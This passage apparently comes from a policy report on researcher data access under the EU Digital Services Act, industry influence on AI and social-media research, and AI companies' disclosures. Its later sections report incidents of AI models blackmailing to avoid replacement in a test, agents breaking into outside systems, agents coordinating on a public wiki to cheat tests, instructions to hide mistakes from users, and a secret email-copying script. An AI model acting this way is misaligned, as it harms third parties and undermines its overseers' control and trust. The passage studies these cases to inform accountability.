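The last item means that a researcher could ask for results like those of Project Daisy, the test of hidden like counts that the public learned about from a leak. But researchers have to know that data exist before they can ask for them, which was a problem even for the academics on the 2020 election project. Platforms therefore have to publish catalogues of the data they hold. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the law never defines "data" and argues that platforms read the word narrowly, as ready-made sets of anonymous totals.

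Researchers apply for non-public data through an online portal. They have to show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the project, explain how they will keep the data safe and promise to publish the results. They also have to show that they need the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children, or measures against one. Researchers can live anywhere, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*.

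The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on the application, though a regulator in the applicants' own country may give an opinion. For 15 of the 25 designated services, the deciding regulator is Ireland's media regulator, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). If the deciding regulator approves the project, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.

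The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. The only grounds are that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. The request must also propose another way to meet the researchers' needs. The regulator decides, and a platform that still objects can seek mediation or go to court.

The regulator is supposed to settle questions about users' privacy when it judges whether applicants can protect the data. Platforms cannot later cite privacy as a separate ground for objecting. This is sensible because a regulator has less reason than a platform to use privacy as an excuse to withhold data.

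### The first year of access to non-public data

Three researchers from two Dutch universities, including Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted TikTok data on Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which paid influencers and political live streams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that it failed on five of seven criteria.

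The Irish regulator asked the team for proof that its members were researchers. They had the jobs and the documents to prove it, but the documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. The regulator also asked for more information about their independence from commercial interests, their data security, their reasons for requesting those data and dates, and what they could publish without exposing personal data. Two members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so the team was better prepared than most applicants would be.

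Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They applied before the regulators had issued much guidance, and they treated a legal procedure like a research grant application. They now advise researchers to involve their university's legal, data protection and security staff from the start. A large university can do this, but a small nonprofit probably can't. They also write that, as citizens, they would be disappointed if Europe gave out such sensitive data without strict safeguards.

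By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is about two per designated service in almost seven months. The Irish law firm Matheson reported around mid-year that Ireland's regulator had not yet sent any platform a request for data. No study based on non-public data obtained under this provision, the law's most ambitious, seems to have appeared since, though even a project approved that summer would hardly have had time to publish by December.

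### X, Meta and TikTok

The rules on public data took effect earlier, and the Commission has enforced them. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Its reasons became public when a US House committee that considers the DSA a form of censorship obtained the decision under subpoena and posted it online.

As Marsh and Seiling recount, X had no procedure for assessing researchers' applications for data during the first five months the rules were in force, and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees handled the requests part-time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply, but required applicants to answer within two weeks. The Commission ruled that platforms can't charge eligible researchers for access to public data, or turn them away because they have no university post or live outside the EU. It also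 ruled that X can't forbid them to scrape public posts. Scraping lets researchers check the data a platform supplies.

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply, which includes free access for researchers and an outside audit. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient. X has six months to carry it out. If it does, then in January 2027 researchers will get the access that the law has required since 2023, unless X wins its pending court case.

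Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, reports that none of the applicants to X in a tracker of researchers' experiences got direct access. Bruns cites a rejection rate of about three quarters at X and an approval rate of about three quarters at TikTok. The two accounts of X can both be true if the applicants X did not reject were stuck answering further questions, as Samuel describes.

TikTok's approval rate is a poor measure of what researchers receive. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok and Meta had burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). TikTok's case was still open that December.

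On 30 November 2026 Meta made binding commitments to the Commission, but they concern how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that the Commission is still investigating whether Meta offers an adequate tool for following elections in real time, a question that arose from CrowdTangle's closure. It is unclear what will happen to the finding about researchers' access.

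### What could carry over to AI companies' usage records

Article 40 may already apply to ChatGPT. Bruns, reporting on a conference talk in September 2026, writes that ChatGPT has recently joined the list of designated services as a search engine, because the DSA has no category for AI services. It matters how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, since someone who asks it for advice about depression may not be using its search function.

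The procedure for non-public data would suit AI companies' usage records fairly well. A researcher could ask how often teenagers mention suicide to a chatbot and how the chatbot responds. The regulator would decide whether the question was worth answering, so the company could not refuse because the answer might embarrass it. A catalogue of internal data would also make it harder for a company to keep quiet about what it measures.

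Researchers should not normally receive the text of people's chatbot conversations. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of about 650,000 people with numbers in place of their names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. People tell chatbots far more than they type into a search box. Adding noise to counts protects people's privacy, but it can't disguise the personal details in a conversation, such as a letter about someone's divorce.

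It would be safer for the company to run the researcher's analysis on its own records and hand over only totals. But the researcher would then have to trust the company to include everyone, which was the weakness of Social Science One. The researcher could partly check this by holding many test conversations from ordinary accounts, without telling the company which accounts they were, and seeing whether the totals included them.

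The rules on public data would be much less useful for AI research, because chatbot conversations are private and there is almost nothing to scrape. But if, as the Commission reasoned about X, a platform can't use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from collecting public posts, lawmakers could still apply the same principle to AI companies whose terms forbid safety testing.

AI companies would also have a stronger case than social-media platforms for withholding data as confidential. Their records contain the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train its own model, and successful attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A regulator would need technical staff to judge whether releasing the data would be dangerous or the company was using that as an excuse.

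Article 40 covers risks from very large services that people in the EU use. It would not give researchers the records of a model that a company is still testing or keeps for its own staff. The logs of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test, so researchers probably could not have obtained them under Article 40 even if it worked perfectly.

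## What counts of published papers show about company influence

AI companies hold nearly all the records of how people use their products, so outsiders might publish little about the effects of those products, and the companies might publish mainly what suits them. Several groups of researchers have looked for these patterns by counting papers. A count covers hundreds or thousands of studies, so it shows what is typical better than a few leaked documents do, but it leaves out unpublished work.

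### What AI companies and universities study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. To find those on safety or reliability, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk" and "bias", then used an OpenAI model to check the matches. This left 1,178 papers, and they used a model to assign each one to one of eight categories. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, the researchers credited the company with half the paper and half its citations.

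Counted this way, the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but the companies' papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities'. Google, including its DeepMind laboratory, wrote 63% of the company papers and had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the universities. About one in six company papers was on safety and reliability, compared with one in eight university papers.

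Citation totals depend heavily on a few famous papers. The data seem to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Adding it would move OpenAI from slightly below Stanford to far above it. Researchers may also cite a company's paper because they use its method or model, whatever they think of the company's views on risk.

The study's main criticism is that companies concentrate on work done before a model's release, especially testing and alignment (training a model to do what people intend), and neglect what happens once people use it. Only about 15% to 35% of the papers on testing dealt substantively with use after release. This range is rough because it comes from two AI models that left many papers unclassified. The proportions appear to have been similar for companies and universities, so the neglect is not specific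 to companies.

The categories probably exaggerate the imbalance. The study defines alignment as work done before release, and it includes in that category some papers on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy matters mostly because of its effect on users. The study's results on ethics and bias show a clearer difference between the two groups, since by the end of the period almost all the attention to these subjects came from universities.

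Strauss and colleagues separately searched for words connected with eight areas of risk. The table shows the number of matching papers per 1,000 generative AI papers that each group published.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Rate at universities | Rate at companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
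| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks, because only 4% of company papers deal with them, but only 6% of university papers do. Companies devote a smaller share of their papers than universities do to medicine and misinformation, and about twice as large a share to errors, presumably because customers complain about errors. The shares on persuasion and addiction hardly differ. The researchers found no paper from either group on addiction to chatbots or on people forming relationships with them, although lawsuits over both had already begun.

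The search probably missed some relevant papers. Its listed medical terms are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it could easily miss a paper on how chatbots respond to depressed teenagers. The researchers also did not search Meta's website, and they left out system cards. They belong to a project that wants AI companies to disclose more, and they mainly recommend giving outsiders data on how people use AI systems. The counts are consistent with the idea that a lack of data holds outsiders back, but they can't show that universities would study these risks if they had the data.

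### Researchers who move to companies

The companies' lead in citations may partly reflect whom they hire. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The share was 71% in 2022, according to Stanford's AI Index. These figures are several years old and cover only first jobs, so they leave out professors who move to industry later.

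Companies can also offer researchers far more computing power and money than universities can. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. By 2024, 90% of notable AI models came from industry.

This movement makes it harder to divide papers into company research and independent research. A professor who left Google last year counts as an academic, as does a doctoral student who hopes to work there. Many papers also have both company and academic authors. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of these papers at leading AI conferences was flat from 2010 to 2017 and then rose until 2020 or 2021. Judging an academic's independence requires looking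 at their career as well as the employer named on the paper.

### Ties to industry in social-media research

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* counts company ties among 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The researchers searched public records on all 1,210 authors for ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. A tie could be funding, a job or a paper written with a company employee. A paper counted as tied if any author had a tie recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rules, which go back three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

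By this definition, 49% of the papers had a tie to industry, but only 20% mentioned one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

Only about a fifth of the authors had any known tie. But those who did publish a lot, and authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had one. People with ties also help decide which papers by others get published. About a third of the papers that had an academic editor went to an editor with a recent tie, and none of those papers disclosed it.

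Among the 82 reviewers whom the journals named, 30% had ties. If this rate holds for reviewers in general and each paper has two, there is a 51% chance that at least one of them has a tie. The researchers therefore estimate that only one paper in five had no ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. This estimate is the least certain in the study, because few reviewers agree to be named and those who do may not be typical.

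The definition of a tie is broad enough to cover the 2018 deactivation experiment, because Hunt Allcott worked for Microsoft Research, even though Facebook had no part in the study. Co-authorship with company employees was the most common kind of tie, and many academics probably don't think of a co-author at Google as a competing interest. This may explain some of the failure to disclose, but probably not much, since the mix of ties was similar in papers that disclosed them and papers that didn't.

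But the search must have missed many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public sources revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Consulting fees, gifts and shares often leave no public record.

The four researchers had already argued in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that companies distort this field. They have not released their data because, they say, it would identify individuals, so others can't easily check their coding. They do disclose their own connections, including Microsoft's funding of a research centre that two of them belong to.

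The study did not test whether papers with company ties reach conclusions that favour the companies, so the ties do not by themselves show bias. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, much of which uses experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in research on how content spreads through platforms. In research on mental health, the subject of most of the lawsuits against Meta, ties were about as common as in the whole sample.

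The researchers suspect that companies prefer work that puts the blame on users. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* says that Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted studies of ways to discourage users from sharing bad content. Access to data doesn't explain the pattern well, because outsiders can run experiments with headlines without a platform's help but often need that help to study how platforms work. The pattern would be explained by industrial selection, in which companies fund scientists who already favour convenient questions or methods. But companies may also have changed what some scientists chose to study, and the counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

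Counting papers by topic also doesn't measure how well a study was designed. Twitter tested whether notes written by users reduce the spread of misleading posts, and reported that they did. But it measured engagement only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing was already over. Later research found that such delays left the notes with no detectable effect. A count by topic would list both studies as papers on misinformation.

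Papers with company ties received about twice as much attention from researchers, policymakers and the press as other papers did. Companies may have promoted them, or better data may have made them more interesting.

### Who reports tests of AI's social impact

Reuel and colleagues compare counts of what developers report when they release a model and what others report about it. In the table, each outside result is one source's evaluation of one model, so a website that ranks 50 models can add 50 to the total.

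| Topic | Share of 186 release reports that cover it | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, violent or culturally offensive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 8% | 0 |

Outside researchers published most on subjects they could study by asking a model questions, and reported nothing on working conditions. The large number of papers on offensive content also reflects developers' priorities, because companies worry that such content will damage their reputations.

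Volunteers scored how much detail each source gave on each topic, from 0 for no mention to 3 for a test described well enough for a reader to understand fully or repeat. When two volunteers scored the same item, they agreed exactly 85% of the time. Sources from developers averaged 0.77, and those from outsiders averaged 2.64.

This comparison is unfair to developers. A release report scored 0 for every topic it omitted, while an outside paper entered the sample only because it had tested one of the topics. If omitted topics are excluded, the study's published averages imply a score of about 1.7 for developers, which roughly halves the gap but leaves it substantial. The scores also measure detail, not quality, so a badly designed test can score 3 if it is fully described.

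The changes over time are harder to dismiss, because each company is compared with its own past. Meta reported thorough tests for bias in its early language models but mentioned such tests only vaguely for its most recent one. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. Companies had already reported on both subjects, so a lack of methods can't fully explain the declines.

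Interviews with ten people who work on AI evaluation, half of them at for-profit developers, suggest some motives. One company employee said that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". A third explanation was that evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. The researchers interviewed so few people, all found through their contacts, that the interviews can't show whether companies more often hide results or skip the tests.

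Neither AI count covers much of the testing for the most dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Companies report many of these tests in system cards, which Strauss and colleagues excluded. Reuel and colleagues included system cards but looked only at social impact, so they left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

### Papers that companies do not publish

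A company can look more open in counts of published papers while telling the public less. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined papers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, while the remaining company papers were better documented. This may be because companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage, so they have little to lose by including the code and data.

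For example, a company might publish 40 studies one year, 20 of them with code. If it does 40 similar studies the next year but publishes only the 20 with code, the share of its papers that include code rises from 50% to 100%, although the public learns less.

Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a press report that the company might be holding research back for competitive reasons. But Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less in the same data. Universities have much less reason to keep research secret, so part of the fall may only be due to recent papers missing from the database. Outsiders can't tell how much of Google DeepMind's decline was due to secrecy without knowing how many studies its staff completed, which the company does not publish.

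## What AI companies have disclosed and withheld about their own products

Enough cases are now documented to tell when AI companies have reported bad news themselves and when someone else reported it first. The companies have published far more about their models' faults than Meta published about Instagram's. They have been most open about faults found in their own tests and have disclosed much less about how chatbots affect their users.

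### Faults that companies volunteered

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. The model had access to emails showing that the company was about to replace it with another model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values, it threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

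Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few ways to avoid replacement other than blackmail, so the figure doesn't show how often Claude would blackmail a real customer. But Anthropic published the figure voluntarily, even though it was bad publicity.

OpenAI made a more embarrassing admission after an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that some of its testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. The company had released the update anyway because its measurements and a trial with a small number of users looked good. It had no specific test for sycophancy. Users were already complaining, so OpenAI had to say something, but it didn't have to reveal that it had overruled its testers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in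 Tech Research* found no comparable account from Facebook of a safety measure that had failed.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported another failure of its tests, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. The company's usual pre-deployment checks had missed unwanted behavior by an internal model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture.

### When agents reached other people's systems

These faults were in the companies' own products, but in 2026 several companies' agents also got into other people's systems, so the companies had to decide whom to tell and when.

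The table gives the dates for the best-documented cases. The dates in the first and fifth rows come from the companies' own accounts, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the Australian dates come from emails tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) describes Meta's case.

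| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one of the three | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From May | Weeks before September, perhaps June | Unknown | 4 September | Reuters |
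| Google: a test | May | Unknown | Unknown | September, when Google confirmed it | Unclear |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | About 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 16 July for the break-in, 21 July for OpenAI's part in it | Hugging Face, then OpenAI about its own role |
| Meta: an outside organisation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August | Apparently Meta |

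Anthropic was the most forthcoming. Prompted by OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, it searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. It also reported that one model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company and carried on attacking. Anthropic presented the episode favourably, describing it as closer to an operational mistake than a failure of alignment and listing how OpenAI's case differed, but it gave readers enough facts to disagree.

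The table makes Anthropic look better than it should in one respect. The company told the victims three days after it found the incidents, but the earliest dated from April, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed for about three months. A company that rarely checks its records can promptly report everything it finds and still leave victims uninformed.

OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were involved in the break-in a day after OpenAI had made the link. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI might not have been able to hide its role for long. It is also unclear when OpenAI first knew it had a problem. OpenAI says an internal team saw in late May that agents were using an improvised message board and going online without permission, but the people who dealt with a related failure in July did not know how significant this was. California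 sued the company on 17 November, alleging that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). No court has ruled on those claims.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

An agent researching medical spending for OpenAI broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

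OpenAI's email arrived 84 days after the break-in, which the company had known about for at least 29 days. It went to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. In a statement relayed by Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Such caution makes sense before a public announcement, but much less before warning a website's owner about a security hole, because somebody else could use the hole in the meantime.

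The government caused some of the later delay. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. The agency's head of information security also told someone in the responsible minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent. The public might therefore have learned sooner if OpenAI had been free to choose. A rule requiring companies to tell victims would not ensure that everyone else finds out.

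### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also spent about two months on DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers, where they swapped tips on cheating in the company's tests. Two independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the messages in late August while looking for stray agents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

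*OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which did not fully address the accusation about executives. A congressman said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer. By 7 September, however, OpenAI had sent the European Commission a report about the wiki. The EU's AI Act can require such reports, but no American law did.

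The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) reports that the researchers suspect OpenAI knew about the agents' posts in June, because the site received visits from internet addresses associated with the company that month and the posts then fell sharply. This evidence is suggestive, but the visitors may not have understood what they saw, or may not have told anyone senior.

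In its defence, OpenAI said it had thought of the wiki as another example of misalignment, a model failing to do what people intend, and had already published similar examples. It added that the industry had no standard for reporting them. But thousands of edits to somebody else's website are different from an odd result in a laboratory. A moderator of the wiki had been deleting the agents' pages since June, presumably without knowing where they came from.

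In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in August that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies had kept quiet. (Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the group that campaigns for independent verification.) They gave too little credit to Hugging Face, which had noticed the attack on itself. A few weeks later, two researchers exposed an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, but they could do so only because the agents had written on public pages. No outside researcher could have looked at the Medicare files, which were on a government server.

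Most such incidents are missing from the table. By 26 September, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Many of these cases may have been trivial, and OpenAI says that the Hugging Face incident was the worst it has found. But the public hasn't seen the other cases, so it can't check that claim.

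### OpenAI's timetable for reporting faults

Twelve days after the Reuters story, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six cases. Any employee can now flag a case, and the company's safety staff decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI aims to disclose cases that are ready to publish within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify an outsider, have no fixed timetable.

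A deadline would matter most for that last category. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the six reports did not appear to mention Medicare, which OpenAI had known about for a month, and that the slow track would explain the omission.

The targets would still be a large improvement. The dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* suggest that OpenAI had known about at least three of the six cases since 25 May. The public therefore waited 114 days to learn of them, whereas a 12-day target would have produced reports by mid-June.

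OpenAI warned readers not to treat the cases as a measure of how often its models misbehave, but it did give rates for one of them. On long tasks, its models write summaries of their progress for themselves, and some of these contained instructions to hide mistakes from the user. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) reports that monitoring found such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries checked during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The apparent eightfold improvement could be partly due to weaker detection, because OpenAI's own tests found that Astra's written reasoning reveals much less about possible misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

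On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran the scripts, which made the incident easier to disclose than the Medicare case.

### Research that companies are said to have held back

The evidence that AI companies have suppressed research comes mostly from staff, many of them anonymous, because an unpublished study, unlike an incident, usually leaves no trace on computers outside the company.

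In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on possible economic harms of AI, such as lost jobs, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, who went to METR, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work and that the company had expanded the team's scope. In an internal memo, its chief strategy officer wrote that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, because it is also putting AI into the world.

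The memo suggests that a finding of harm might have to wait until the company had something to offer in response, but it contains no admission that anything was suppressed. *Wired* did not identify a finished study that OpenAI had blocked. Until somebody does, the case rests on what former colleagues say about the mood of the team, which is some evidence but much weaker than the Meta documents.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Some of this is ordinary commercial secrecy, but researchers also said that the company had blocked a paper that compared Google's Gemini unfavourably with its rivals, and another about a weakness in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Google DeepMind said it was updating its policies so that its teams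 could keep publishing, and a person close to the company said that it routinely publishes work on security flaws.

If the account of the Gemini paper is right, it describes a clear case of selective disclosure. The tougher rules might also explain part of the fall in Google DeepMind's output that Strauss and colleagues found.

In May 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI also made departing employees sign an unusually restrictive agreement. They had to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI dropped it that year and released former employees from it. The threat may well have kept people quiet without being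 carried out, so nobody can tell how many warnings it prevented.

In a smaller leak like Haugen's, Reuters saw more than 24 internal posts in which Meta employees described things the company's AI agent, Muse, had done unprompted, including reading one employee's private messages on Signal. Meta called the cases of access to Signal isolated and blamed several of the others on hallucinations, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Outsiders can't tell from these posts how often Muse does such things, because they don't know how many employees were using it. Meta could work out the rate but has not published it.

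### What chatbots do to their users

The closest parallel to the Instagram research is research on chatbots and their users' state of mind. In an article about the verdicts against Meta, CNBC noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had hired many researchers to study how AI affects people, and now had to ask whether it was in their interest to keep paying for that work (quoted in Currier, 2026, *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*).

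The most substantial work so far came out in March 2025, when OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two linked studies. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used software to search more than three million conversations for signs of emotion, so that nobody had to read them, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were rare overall, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a large share of them.

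The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised experiment in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and told them to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, depended on it more and saw less of other people.

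Headlines focused on that last result, but it did not come from the random assignment, because participants chose how long to talk. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer, just as unhappy people may spend more time on Facebook. The ChatGPT study can compare a voice with text, but every group used the chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

Outsiders could read the methods in detail, and OpenAI released the instructions its software used to classify conversations. But outsiders could not run those instructions on the same conversations or find out how often the software misclassified jokes as despair. They also could not follow the heavy users for another year, which OpenAI could do at any time.

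Company data can also correct outsiders' beliefs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), written largely by OpenAI staff, found that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, although many people had believed that therapy and companionship were among the main uses of chatbots. The low share is less reassuring given that people were then sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, which makes roughly 48 million a day on these subjects. The sample also excluded users who had given their age as under 18, the group that parents and courts worry about most.

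### A million people a week

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. Two months earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself had sued the company. The last column of the table applies the estimates to the 800 million weekly users that Altman had announced in October.

| What the conversations contained | Share of users in a given week | Number of people |
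|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Meta never volunteered anything like this about Instagram. OpenAI also reported that the version of GPT-5 it had released that August behaved as the company wanted only 77% of the time on a set of difficult conversations about self-harm. But it published these figures in an announcement that a new version scored 91%, so readers learned about the problem and the improvement together.

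The estimates don't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal in any given week even if chatbots did not exist, and some of them may have found the conversation helpful. To tell whether ChatGPT helped, harmed or had no effect on them, OpenAI would have to look at what happened to them over time.

OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change the figures a lot because the conversations are so rare. If the software wrongly flagged one user in every 1,000, it would flag about 800,000 people who had no suicidal intentions, two-thirds of the 1.2 million. It could also miss people who hint at their plans without stating them. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, but when they rated the chatbot's answers, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

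Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety work at OpenAI, complained in *The New York Times* the next day that the company had given no earlier figures for comparison. Without them, nobody outside the company could tell whether the problem was growing or whether OpenAI's changes had helped. He wanted OpenAI to publish such numbers regularly. This would take very little work, since it already had the software and the conversations.

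### What has come out since

In January 2026, Anthropic published a more searching study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used software to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300, for example where Claude confirmed a user's theory that someone was persecuting them. They also found that such conversations seemed to be becoming more common, and that users tended to rate them more highly than others. A company that trained its chatbot to earn high ratings could therefore make the problem worse.

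A company focused on its image would have been tempted to withhold this finding. But it has the same limits as OpenAI's estimates, because software judged the conversations and outsiders can't read them. The researchers measured the potential for harm in the conversations and mostly could not see what users did afterwards.

OpenAI has also described on its alignment blog how it searches past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood is getting worse. It reports that conversations with such signs are about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of its rules for model behavior. It is unclear which causes which, since a user in a bad mood may provoke bad answers. OpenAI could still use the method to learn things that no outsider can, such as whether users' moods worsen more often after a new model comes out. It uses the method to find faults in its models and has not published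 results regularly.

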